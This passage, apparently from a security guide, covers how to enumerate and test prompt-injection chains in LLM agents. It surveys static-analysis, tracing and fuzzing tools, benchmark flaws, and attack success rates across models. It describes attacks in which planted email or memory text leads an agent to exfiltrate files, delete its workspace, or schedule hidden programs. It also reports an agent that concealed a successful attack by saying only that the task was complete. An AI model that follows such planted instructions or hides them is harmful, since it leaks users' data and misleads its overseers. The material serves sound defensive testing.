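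Calls to external tools are the largest group, yet AgentSecGraph found dependency evidence for only about one in nine of them, and they had a lower share of possible guards than any other group. One likely reason is that frameworks hide many of the relevant links. The tool's analysis is also mostly local, so it can lose track of a value that passes through several functions, and it is weaker for TypeScript and JavaScript than for Python. An analyst therefore shouldn't discard the 58.85% of candidates without dependency evidence, because some of them are connected to the agent in ways the tool couldn't follow.

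### What the AgentSecGraph results mean

Cui also reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 repositories under controlled conditions, sometimes replacing the harmful effect with a harmless one. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another is awaiting disclosure. The other 20 had protections or limits on their use that ruled out a vulnerability under the conditions tested.

The 20 guarded behaviours show that a stranger's text can influence a powerful operation without creating a vulnerability. They would still belong on an exposure list, with their guards noted. The sample wasn't random, so the result of one vulnerable behaviour in 22 can't be used to estimate how common vulnerabilities are among such behaviours. Five language models helped decide which candidates to inspect first, though their opinions did not count as evidence.

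Another experiment compared three views of the same candidate. The first keeps only the operation, the second adds its external effect and basic structure, and the third is AgentSecGraph's full graph. Cui used nine cases from two repositories and checked five elements in each, 45 in total: the operation, the effect, the dependency, the trust boundary and whether there was a guard.

| View | Elements kept | Share | Guards shown |
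|---|---|---|---|
| Operation only | 9 | 20.0% | 0 of 5 |
| Simplified graph | 18 | 40.0% | 0 of 5 |
| Full graph | 41 | 91.1% | 5 of 5 |

The first two results follow almost entirely from the design. A view that keeps one of five elements will score 20%, and one that keeps two will score 40%. The full graph's score is more informative because the tool had to recover the dependencies and guards from real code.

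The full graph lost four elements, one in each of the four cases where a reviewer had confirmed that there was no guard. The graph has no way to record this finding. If a candidate's graph contains no guard, the analyst can't tell whether the code lacks one or AgentSecGraph missed it. A field with the values "found", "confirmed absent" and "unknown" would fix this and would also be useful in a manual inventory.

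Cui makes clear that none of these figures measures recall, vulnerability detection accuracy, or the share of vulnerable agents. Measuring recall requires a list of the operations that the tool should have found. Cui compiled 344 operations from the two repositories, but reviewers haven't independently checked all of them, so the preprint gives no recall figure. Until they do, the results mainly show that the method can run on a large collection of code and record useful context.

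### AgentFlow and the links in frameworks

AgentFlow focuses on the links that AgentSecGraph rarely recovered. Wang and colleagues wrote rules that translate 143 constructs from five agent frameworks into one kind of graph. These constructs include the decorators that register tools and the arguments that hand work to another agent. The graph's nodes represent agents, prompts, models, memory, tools and other capabilities, and control policies such as approval.

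The graph has three kinds of edge. The first connects an agent to its parts, the second shows which agent or tool can run next, and the third shows where data can go. For example, if two agents share a memory, data can flow through it from the first agent to the second. A tool that needs approval stays connected to its agent, with the approval policy on the path between them.

To look for risks, AgentFlow searches for a prompt p, an agent a and a sensitive tool c that satisfy three conditions:

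1. Data can flow from p to a.
2. Control can pass from a to c.
3. Data from a can enter c's arguments.

The search starts from prompts, but the office assistant receives email and web pages as the results of tool calls. AgentFlow's graph also records the data that tools return, so the analyst could start the search from the tools that read strangers' text instead. The search would then come much closer to finding the assistant's ten chains.

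Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 real agent programs and found possible prompt-to-tool risks in 238 (4.4%). The most common effect was sending data outside, in 129 programs, followed by file access in 74, database queries in 42, and running commands or code in 41. Some programs had more than one of these effects.

They then inspected 100 reports by hand and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 incorrect reports, the path from prompt to tool was real, but they considered the tool harmless. Of those 25, 13 involved local files that the agent could not write or delete, seven involved read-only database queries, and five involved restricted calculators.

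For the office assistant, however, reading a private file is a step toward disclosure. An analyst worried about leaks would want to keep the file and database cases, at least where the agent can also send data out. If all 20 counted as correct, precision would be 93%, so the figure depends partly on which harms the analyst wants to prevent.

In a sample of 100 unreported agents with privileged tools, AgentFlow had missed risks in nine. The main causes were custom wrappers around commands, tools attached while the program was running, and ways of connecting agents that the rules did not cover. Recall depends on how many such unreported agents there were in total. If the sample was representative, about 90 of every 1,000 would have risks that AgentFlow missed.

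### Agent Audit and configuration files

An agent's permissions are often set in configuration files rather than in its code. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) combines taint analysis with checks of these files. For example, it reads the settings for MCP server connections and looks for overly broad file access, unverified servers and exposed passwords or keys. It can therefore recover some of the evidence of privilege that AgentSecGraph lacks.

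Agent Audit's taint analysis stays within single functions. It treats a function's parameters and a model's output as sources, and operations such as running a command as sinks. A finding starts with a confidence score of 0.90 inside a recognised tool and 0.55 in an ordinary function. A step that cleans or checks the data multiplies the score by 0.20. Agent Audit marks findings that score at least 0.92 for immediate action, issues warnings for those from 0.60, reports those from 0.30 as information, and suppresses the rest.

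For a tool that runs whatever command the model supplies, these rules lead to an odd result:

| How the tool runs the command | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.90 | Warning |
| Through a separate function | 0.55 | Information |
| Directly, after checking that the command is text | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 | Suppressed |

All three versions are equally dangerous, because every command the model writes is text. Agent Audit's published list of cleaning steps includes Python's type check, `isinstance`, although the tool makes many other adjustments, so the final scores could differ. Suppressing weak findings makes sense for developers who want few false alarms, but for an enumeration it is safer to keep the path and record the check as a possible guard, as AgentSecGraph does.

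Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on a benchmark they had built from 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities. Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms, for a recall of 95.24% and a precision of 86.96%. Of two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep found 10 and Bandit found 11. Much of the gap came from credentials and MCP settings, which accounted for 22 of the 42 vulnerabilities and are mostly not covered by the general-purpose scanners.

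### Searching for an input that works

Fuzzing runs an agent on many generated inputs and watches whether text reaches a sink, rather than predicting whether it can. LLMSmith (2024) was an early system for finding flaws that let attackers run code through applications built on language models. AgentFuzz (2025) looks for prompts that drive an agent to a sensitive operation. Wang and colleagues describe both as fuzzing systems whose static analysis often relies on general-purpose engines, which do not model the links in agent frameworks.

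Lv and colleagues compared their own system, AgentLens, with AgentFuzz and Agent Audit on two open-source programs, the agent-building platform Langflow and the coding agent Aider. The table shows how many vulnerabilities they could confirm from each system's findings.

| Program | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 3 | 8 |

In Aider, AgentFuzz found 171 series of calls leading to 44 sinks. Lv and colleagues excluded those outside Aider's normal use and those that gave an attacker no opportunity. AgentFuzz generated 30 starting messages from the rest, but none reached a sink. AgentFuzz tests one prompt at a time, whereas AgentLens can build up to an attack over several turns. For the office assistant, a single-prompt test would miss every delayed variant that passes through the notes.

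In Lv and colleagues' test, Agent Audit's results differed sharply from its 95.24% recall on its creators' benchmark. The benchmark counted flaws at known places in the code, while Lv and colleagues counted only those they could confirm in context. In Langflow, for example, Agent Audit mistook dummy keys in test files for real credentials. AgentLens's creators ran the comparison themselves, and it covered only two programs. Even so, a tool will probably do worse on an unfamiliar agent than on its own benchmark.

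### What traces add

A trace records one run, including the text the model received, the tools it called, the arguments it supplied and the results. It can reveal links that are hard to recover from code, such as one to a tool that an outside server added after the agent started. But it covers only what happened in that run. If the office assistant hasn't paid an invoice this month, this month's traces won't show that it can.

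An analyst can still use traces to find attacks that have never happened. Recording all ten of the assistant's direct chains in full would require ten attacks, but observing the links from inputs to actions requires only five ordinary events: opening an email, fetching a web page, sending an email, running a command and submitting a payment. Because all five use the same context, the analyst can combine either input with any action, then add the possible harms to get the ten chains.

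Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, combine traces with information from the code. Their graph, Agent-BOM, has a static layer with models, prompts, tools and long-term memory. A second layer records each run's inputs, goal, reasoning, decisions, actions and results. Edges between the layers show, for example, which tool an action called or which memory entry it used.

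To investigate a suspicious event, Agent-BOM's software traces backward to its source and forward to its effects. It then checks conditions such as whether the source was trusted and whether a user approved the action. In one demonstration, an attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule in long-term memory, retrieved it in a later session and ran the command. The audit started from the deletion and traced the command back to the memory entry and then to the attacker's message. The office assistant's delayed chains follow the same route.

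In another demonstration, Li and colleagues installed a weather tool with hidden code that read private files and sent them out. The static layer contained the hidden code, and the runtime layer showed that an ordinary weather question had triggered it. An analyst with only one layer would have had either a suspicious tool with no record of its use or an unexplained leak.

Li and colleagues reconstructed four known attacks in OpenClaw in this way as case studies, but did not measure how often Agent-BOM misses an attack or raises a false alarm. Agent-BOM also depends on what the framework records. If the framework doesn't log when the assistant reads its notes, the graph will be missing a step that a delayed attack relies on.

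The reasoning nodes record what the model wrote about its decision, which may not be what caused the decision. Establishing the cause still requires a controlled comparison.

### Effects after the agent has exited

Some harm occurs after the agent's trace has ended. Suppose the office assistant follows a planted instruction and schedules a program to run overnight, then finishes its task and closes. The operating system starts the program hours later, so the assistant's log doesn't show what the program does. A monitor that watches only the assistant and the programs it started directly would also miss this activity.

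*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches labels inside the operating system. Each interaction with the model gets a label, which passes to the programs, files and network connections that the agent's actions affect. When the operating system later opens a labeled file to run a scheduled task, the new program picks up the file's label. An investigator can then trace the program's activity back to the original interaction.

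AgentLoupe traced both attacks in its case studies. One involved a delayed program like this, and the other an instruction saved to a file in one session and followed in a later one. Monitoring lengthened each test task by at most 8%. AgentLoupe needs no changes to the agent, so an owner could use it without access to the agent's source code.

Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels go missing or spread too far. If the office assistant keeps all its notes in one file, a single note influenced by a stranger would label the whole file, and every later session that opened it would appear connected to that stranger. Bao and colleagues limit this spread by starting a new label for each prompt and recording a link to the old one, but an investigator would still have many links to check. The labels also can't follow an email to another company's computer, so the last step of a leak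 may remain invisible.

### Comparing code and traces

The two kinds of evidence have different gaps, as some of the office assistant's links and guards show:

| Link or guard | In the source code | In traces |
|---|---|---|
| The model can run shell commands | Visible if the analysis recognises how the framework registers tools | Visible once the assistant has run one |
| An outside server adds a tool during a run | Usually missing | Visible if the trace records the tool list |
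| A note carries text into a later session | Visible if the analysis recognises the shared store | Visible if the log covers both sessions and the reading of notes |
| The host account can open a private folder | Usually missing, though configuration files may help | Visible only if the assistant has opened it |
| An allowlist blocks a command | The check is visible, but whether it works may not be | Visible only if someone has tried a forbidden command |

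A tool call that appears in a trace but not in the graph built from the code indicates that the analysis missed a link, which may also be missing from the inventory. A path that appears in the code but in no trace may be impossible or just unused, and testing it can help determine which.

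## Testing the paths and keeping the enumeration current

To test a chain, the analyst places untrusted text at the start of the chain and checks whether the harm at the end occurs. Tests show which chains an attacker could complete today, and therefore which most urgently need a safeguard.

### Turning a chain into a test

In chain 3 of the office assistant's inventory, an email leads the assistant to run a command that uploads private files. A test of it has five parts:

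| Part | For chain 3 |
|---|---|
| Precondition | A fresh copy of the assistant has its shell, a dummy private file and a user's request to summarise the inbox |
| Placed content | One email in the inbox contains the planted instruction |
| Target action | The assistant runs a command that sends the file to a server the tester controls |
| Stop condition | The file arrives, the assistant finishes, or it reaches 50 tool calls |
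| Check on the effect | The server's log shows that the file arrived |

The assistant's reply is poor evidence of whether an attack succeeded. A model may claim to have uploaded a file when the command failed, or carry out an attack without mentioning it. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) describes a successful attack on gpt-5.6-terra after which the agent reported only that the user's task was complete.

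Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend checking tool requests, file changes and network traffic records. If a language model has to judge some results, it should not be the model under test, and people should review 10–20% of the automatic labels. The tester also has to reset the assistant between trials, because a note left by one attack could make the next one succeed. For a delayed chain, the reset comes after the second session.

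### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Shaw audited a benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 attack texts had never reached the agent. The benchmark's software inserted an attack only if a description field matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it ran the test without the attack, gave no warning and still counted the run as an attack trial.

The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever the arguments. An agent that ignored the attack and made a legitimate database query could therefore count as compromised. Shaw scored 258 recorded runs by tool name and got an attack success rate of 21.7%. Checking the arguments in the same runs gave 1.2%, or three successful attacks. For the office assistant, a test of chain 1 must check who received the email and what it contained, since sending email is part of the job.

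Shaw's replacement software won't start a test if there is nowhere to insert the attack text, if the user's task would never lead the agent to read that text, or if the success condition can never occur. It also gives the model ten trivial tasks to check that it can use tools. One small model failed all ten. Such a model would resist every attack in the office assistant's tests, but only because it can't send email or run commands.

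### Threat snapshots

Running a whole agent for every trial is slow. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing one model call at a time with a threat snapshot, a record of the moment when an attack could influence the model. This works because a model keeps nothing between calls, so the context contains everything it uses to choose its next output.

A threat snapshot describes the agent and the attack:

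- The agent's state consists of a description of the agent, the point it has reached in its task, and the full context at that point.
- The threat description consists of the attack's category, a function that inserts the attack text into the context, and a function that scores the model's output from 0 to 1.

For chain 1, the context could contain a user's request, a private file and an email with a gap for the attack text. The output would score 1 if it contained a call that sends the file's contents to the attacker's address. The tester could then try hundreds of attack texts without running the email tool. The snapshot would not test any guard between the model's output and the mail server, so testing those guards still requires complete runs.

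Bazinska and colleagues list the threats to a particular agent by pairing attack vectors (ways to deliver the attacker's text) with attack objectives and building a snapshot for each compatible pair. An attacker can type to the model directly or use one of five indirect sources: uploaded documents, files indexed for search, memory entries, tool outputs and tool definitions. The objectives are data exfiltration, content injection, manipulation of decisions, denial of service, compromise of systems and tools, and bypassing content rules. The six vectors and six objectives give 36 pairs to consider.

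The office assistant's emails and web pages are both tool outputs. By pairing tool outputs with content injection, the analyst can find an attack missing from the three attack trees, in which an email makes the assistant send customers a fraudulent link. But the pairs are too coarse to distinguish every chain. The pair of tool outputs and data exfiltration covers six of the ten direct chains, so the analyst still needs the inventory to separate those six by input and tool.

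An analyst can split a longer attack into several snapshots. For a delayed chain, one snapshot would test whether an email gets an instruction into the notes, and another would test whether that note leads to an outgoing email. Bazinska and colleagues suggest taking the lowest snapshot score as a lower bound on the combined risk, because other routes may also succeed. But for a single route, the lowest score is an upper bound on the risk, because every step has to succeed, as at an AND node in an attack tree.

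### What the snapshot study found

Bazinska and colleagues built snapshots for ten applications, including a travel planner, a code reviewer and a legal assistant. Each had three levels of defence: a basic system prompt, a stronger prompt (with more harmless data in the context where relevant), and the basic prompt with the same model also acting as a judge. They turned the snapshots into a game, and 947 players contributed 194,331 different attacks. Of these, 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded.

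The benchmark uses the 210 strongest attacks. Each of the 30 snapshots receives 21 of them, five times each, which makes 3,150 trials per model. The results for 34 models include these findings:

- Turning on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, made most models more secure, but not the smallest ones.
- Larger models were not meaningfully more secure than smaller ones from the same family.
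- Models with private weights generally did better than models with public weights, though the private ones may have had extra filters around them.
- A model's ranking depended on the kind of attack, such as whether it aimed at a tool call or at a text reply.

The 210 selected attacks scored an average of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the weaker set that Bazinska and colleagues released publicly. A team that tests the office assistant only with published attacks could therefore badly underestimate its risk.

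### Newer results from complete runs

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested complete runs of agents that control a computer through shell commands. It combined 40 tasks with 56 attacks, such as stealing a login key or creating an administrator account, and hid the attack instructions in places like files and terminal output. Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without added defences, the attacks' average success rate was 19.6% as judged by a language model and 15.4% as measured by checks for concrete effects.

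| Model | Judged by a model | Checked by effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the safest result on the first measure, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so Nguyen and colleagues warn against concluding that it is the safest. A stop condition that is too strict can make an agent look safe. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as part of its task, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user might have noticed nothing wrong.

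The surrounding software also affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their test software and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of that drop may be chance, since they selected combinations that had succeeded in a single run, and some of those would probably have failed a second run in the original software too.

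*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of variation in a public competition. Participants found successful attacks on all 13 models, but many of these attacks failed when rerun on the same model. In the scenarios with tool-using agents, 4.82% of attempts succeeded. This figure isn't comparable with INFUSE's 19.6%, because it includes participants' unsuccessful drafts and counts an attack as successful only if the agent's reply also met conditions such as hiding the attack.

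More recent models have much lower rates. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a success rate for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The best model from another company in that comparison reached 16.5% within 15 attempts. To learn the office assistant's rate, the owner still has to test the assistant itself, with its own model, prompts and tools.

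### Two rates to report

Dehghantanha and Homayoun define two rates that a tester can calculate from logs of the agent's actions. Unlike Privilege Escalation Distance, which depends only on the graph, both require the agent to run. The Unsafe Action Rate (UAR) is the share of test scenarios in which the agent takes an action that violates policy:

UAR = scenarios with a violation / all scenarios

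The Out-of-Role Action Rate (OORAR) is the share of executed actions that fall outside the agent's role, as defined by a contract listing the permitted actions and parameters:

OORAR = actions outside the contract / all executed actions

Suppose the office assistant takes ten actions in each of 1,000 attack runs, and in 30 of those runs, exactly one action both violates policy and is outside the assistant's contract. Its UAR is 30 / 1,000 = 3%, and its OORAR is 30 / 10,000 = 0.3%.

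The definition of UAR allows scenarios to include both attacks and ordinary tasks. Adding 1,000 ordinary tasks without violations would lower the assistant's UAR from 3% to 1.5%, even though the assistant had not changed. It is better to report UAR separately for each chain, with ordinary tasks in their own group.

OORAR depends on how precise the contract is. If the contract allows the assistant to email any address, sending a private file to a stranger counts as part of its role. Every attack by email could then succeed while OORAR stayed at zero. OORAR is more useful for monitoring a deployed agent, because it needs no planted attacks and a sudden rise may indicate a compromise or a mistake in the agent's setup.

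### How many trials are enough

Dehghantanha and Homayoun give 100 trials per attack vector as an example test budget. At that rate, the office assistant's ten direct chains require 10 × 100 = 1,000 runs. The ten delayed variants need two sessions per run, which adds 2,000 sessions.

If none of the 100 trials of a chain succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. The highest rate p that is reasonably consistent with this result satisfies:

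(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is p = 2.95%, so the 95% upper bound is about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation. The bound applies to each chain separately. For 95% confidence in all ten bounds at once, the tester would have to raise each one to about 5%.

A rate of 3% is high for an attacker who can send many emails. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

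1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78%

Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts with a 4.7% success rate would have reached 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The actual rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts at those keep failing. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than independence predicts.

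The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5's browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, the same calculation would give an upper bound of 2.3%. The bound also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, which is doubtful because attackers change their methods when the old ones fail.

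Reports also differ in what they count as a trial. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* distinguishes the share of attempts that succeed from the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The scenario figure is higher if every scenario gets the same number of attempts and some scenarios have both successes and failures. It is also more useful to the office assistant's owner, because a single success is enough to leak a file.

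### A release gate of two percentage points

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose running security tests automatically whenever the agent changes, with a release gate that blocks any new version whose results are too poor. In their example, the gate blocks a version if UAR rises by more than 2 percentage points on any vector.

At 100 trials per vector, this gate is mostly measuring noise. If the true success rate is 10%, the difference between two test results has a standard error of:

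√(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 4.2 percentage points

The gate would respond to different true changes roughly as follows:

| True success rate, old → new | Chance that the gate blocks the release |
|---|---|
| 10% → 10% | 28% |
| 10% → 12% | 45% |
| 10% → 15% | 70% |

The gate would miss a rise of 2 points more than half the time and would also raise many false alarms. If all ten of the office assistant's direct chains had a true rate of 10%, an unchanged assistant would fail the gate on at least one of them 96% of the time.

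The number of trials needed to tell 10% from 12%, with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference) and the usual 5% significance level, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800 per version

Testing ten chains would take about 38,000 runs of each version. With 100 trials per version, a tester can reliably detect a rise from 10% only if it reaches about 25%. Shaw calculated the statistical power in advance and concluded that 43 attack scenarios were too few to compare defences on gpt-5.6-terra, where only one attack had succeeded without a defence.

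The threshold is also weak when rates are low, because a chain's attack success rate can triple from 1% to 3% and stay within the limit. If each version is compared only with the previous one, the rate could also rise by 2 points at every release. Comparing every version with a fixed baseline would prevent this.

A more practical gate would start with the enumeration. Software can compare the chains and guards of the old and new versions and block the release until someone has reviewed every chain that is new or has lost a guard. This comparison has no sampling noise. The 1,000 runs can then catch large increases in the success rate, and any success that moves money or compromises the host can trigger an investigation regardless of the rate.

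### What a result changes on the list

A chain stays on the list after a failed attack, because the attack text may never have reached the model, the model may not have followed that particular wording, or a guard may have blocked the action. The tester should record which of these happened. If a guard blocked the action, repeating the test without it shows whether that guard was the only thing stopping the attack.

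The position of the injected text also affects whether an attack succeeds. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) varied how many tool results the agent read before reaching the attack. Position had more effect than any other factor tested, and cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 67% of the successful attacks. A test that always places the attack in the fifth email could therefore miss a chain that works from the first. Claude Haiku resisted at every position, though partly because it made few tool calls.

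An attack that fails against one model may succeed against the next. Only 44 of the attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' curated set came from successes against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, and those attacks succeeded 44–81% of the time against each of the other models. A chain should stay on the list until the system no longer contains one of its links, for example because the designer has removed the shell.

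When an attack succeeds that is not on the list, the analyst should find the fact missing from the inventory and work out every other attack it makes possible. Suppose the inventory had omitted the fact that fetching a web page sends data out, and a tester then leaked a file by planting an instruction in an email. Adding only that attack would leave out the same attack started from a web page, as well as the delayed variants of both.

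### When to enumerate again

An enumeration describes one version of an agent. The table lists five events that call for a new enumeration and shows how each affects the office assistant's total of direct and delayed chains.

| Event | Example | What to recompute | Chains, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | The assistant can send calendar invitations to outsiders | The tool's parameters and effects, and a route from every input to each harm it can cause | 20 → 24 |
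| Wider credential | The shell gains access to a payment credential | The harms that every tool using the credential can cause, and any guards it bypasses | 20 → 24 |
| New input | The assistant reads calendar invitations from strangers | Who can write to the input, and a route from it to every action | 20 → 30 |
| New model | The owner switches to another supplier's model | Every success rate, since the routes stay the same | 20 → 20 |
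| New memory | An assistant without notes gains them | What writes to and reads from the store, and the delayed variant of every direct chain | 10 → 20 |

When a tool is added, the tester should run every new chain and repeat a sample of the old ones, because the new tool's description enters the context and could change how the model behaves. When the model changes, the tester should repeat all the tests, even if the new model is more capable. In INFUSE, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% of the time against the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

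Changes to prompts and safeguards leave the attack paths in place but can greatly change how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the average success rate of a set of especially effective attacks from 58.2% to 14.3% by adding explicit warnings about injected instructions to the prompt. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's safeguards reduced the share of successful attempts against Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%. Shortening a prompt to save money, or turning off a safeguard that slows the agent down, could reverse such gains even if no tools are added.

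Some changes happen without a release, such as when an outside server alters a tool the agent already uses. Shaw's software saves a record with every test run, including the model, the defence, the code version and a fingerprint of the test set. If the office assistant's owner also records the tool list, the credentials' permissions and the prompt text, they can compare these records with the running assistant each day to see when the last test results no longer apply.
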